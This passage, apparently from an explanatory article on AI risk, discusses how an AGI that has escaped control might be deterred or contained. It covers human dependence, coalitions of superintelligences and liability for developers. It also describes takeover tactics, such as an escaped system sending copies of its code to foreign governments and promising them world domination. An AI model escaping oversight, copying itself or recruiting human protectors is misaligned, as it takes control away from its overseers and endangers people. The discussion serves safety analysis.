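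If an early escaped system still needed people to run power stations and make chips, killing them would eventually disable it too. That dependence might restrain it even without a threat, but only until robots could do the work. The system might also seek human protectors. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Other states could still threaten a government that accepted.

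If there are several superintelligences, those that remain under control might help contain one that escapes it. According to *The Polarity Problem*, humanity might survive even if most superintelligences were misaligned, because people could still have some influence as part of a coalition. The essay also warns that long wars among superintelligences could kill people as bystanders.

Threats are more likely to work on the people responsible for an AGI before it escapes their control. Tan argues that a large enough legal liability would discourage developers from deploying unsafe AGI, although nobody could collect the money after an existential disaster. A government could similarly warn its rivals that it would treat any attack by their AGI as their own act, which would give them a strong reason to take care beforehand. But once a system had escaped, its former owners might be unable to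 call off an attack, and retaliating against them would not stop it.
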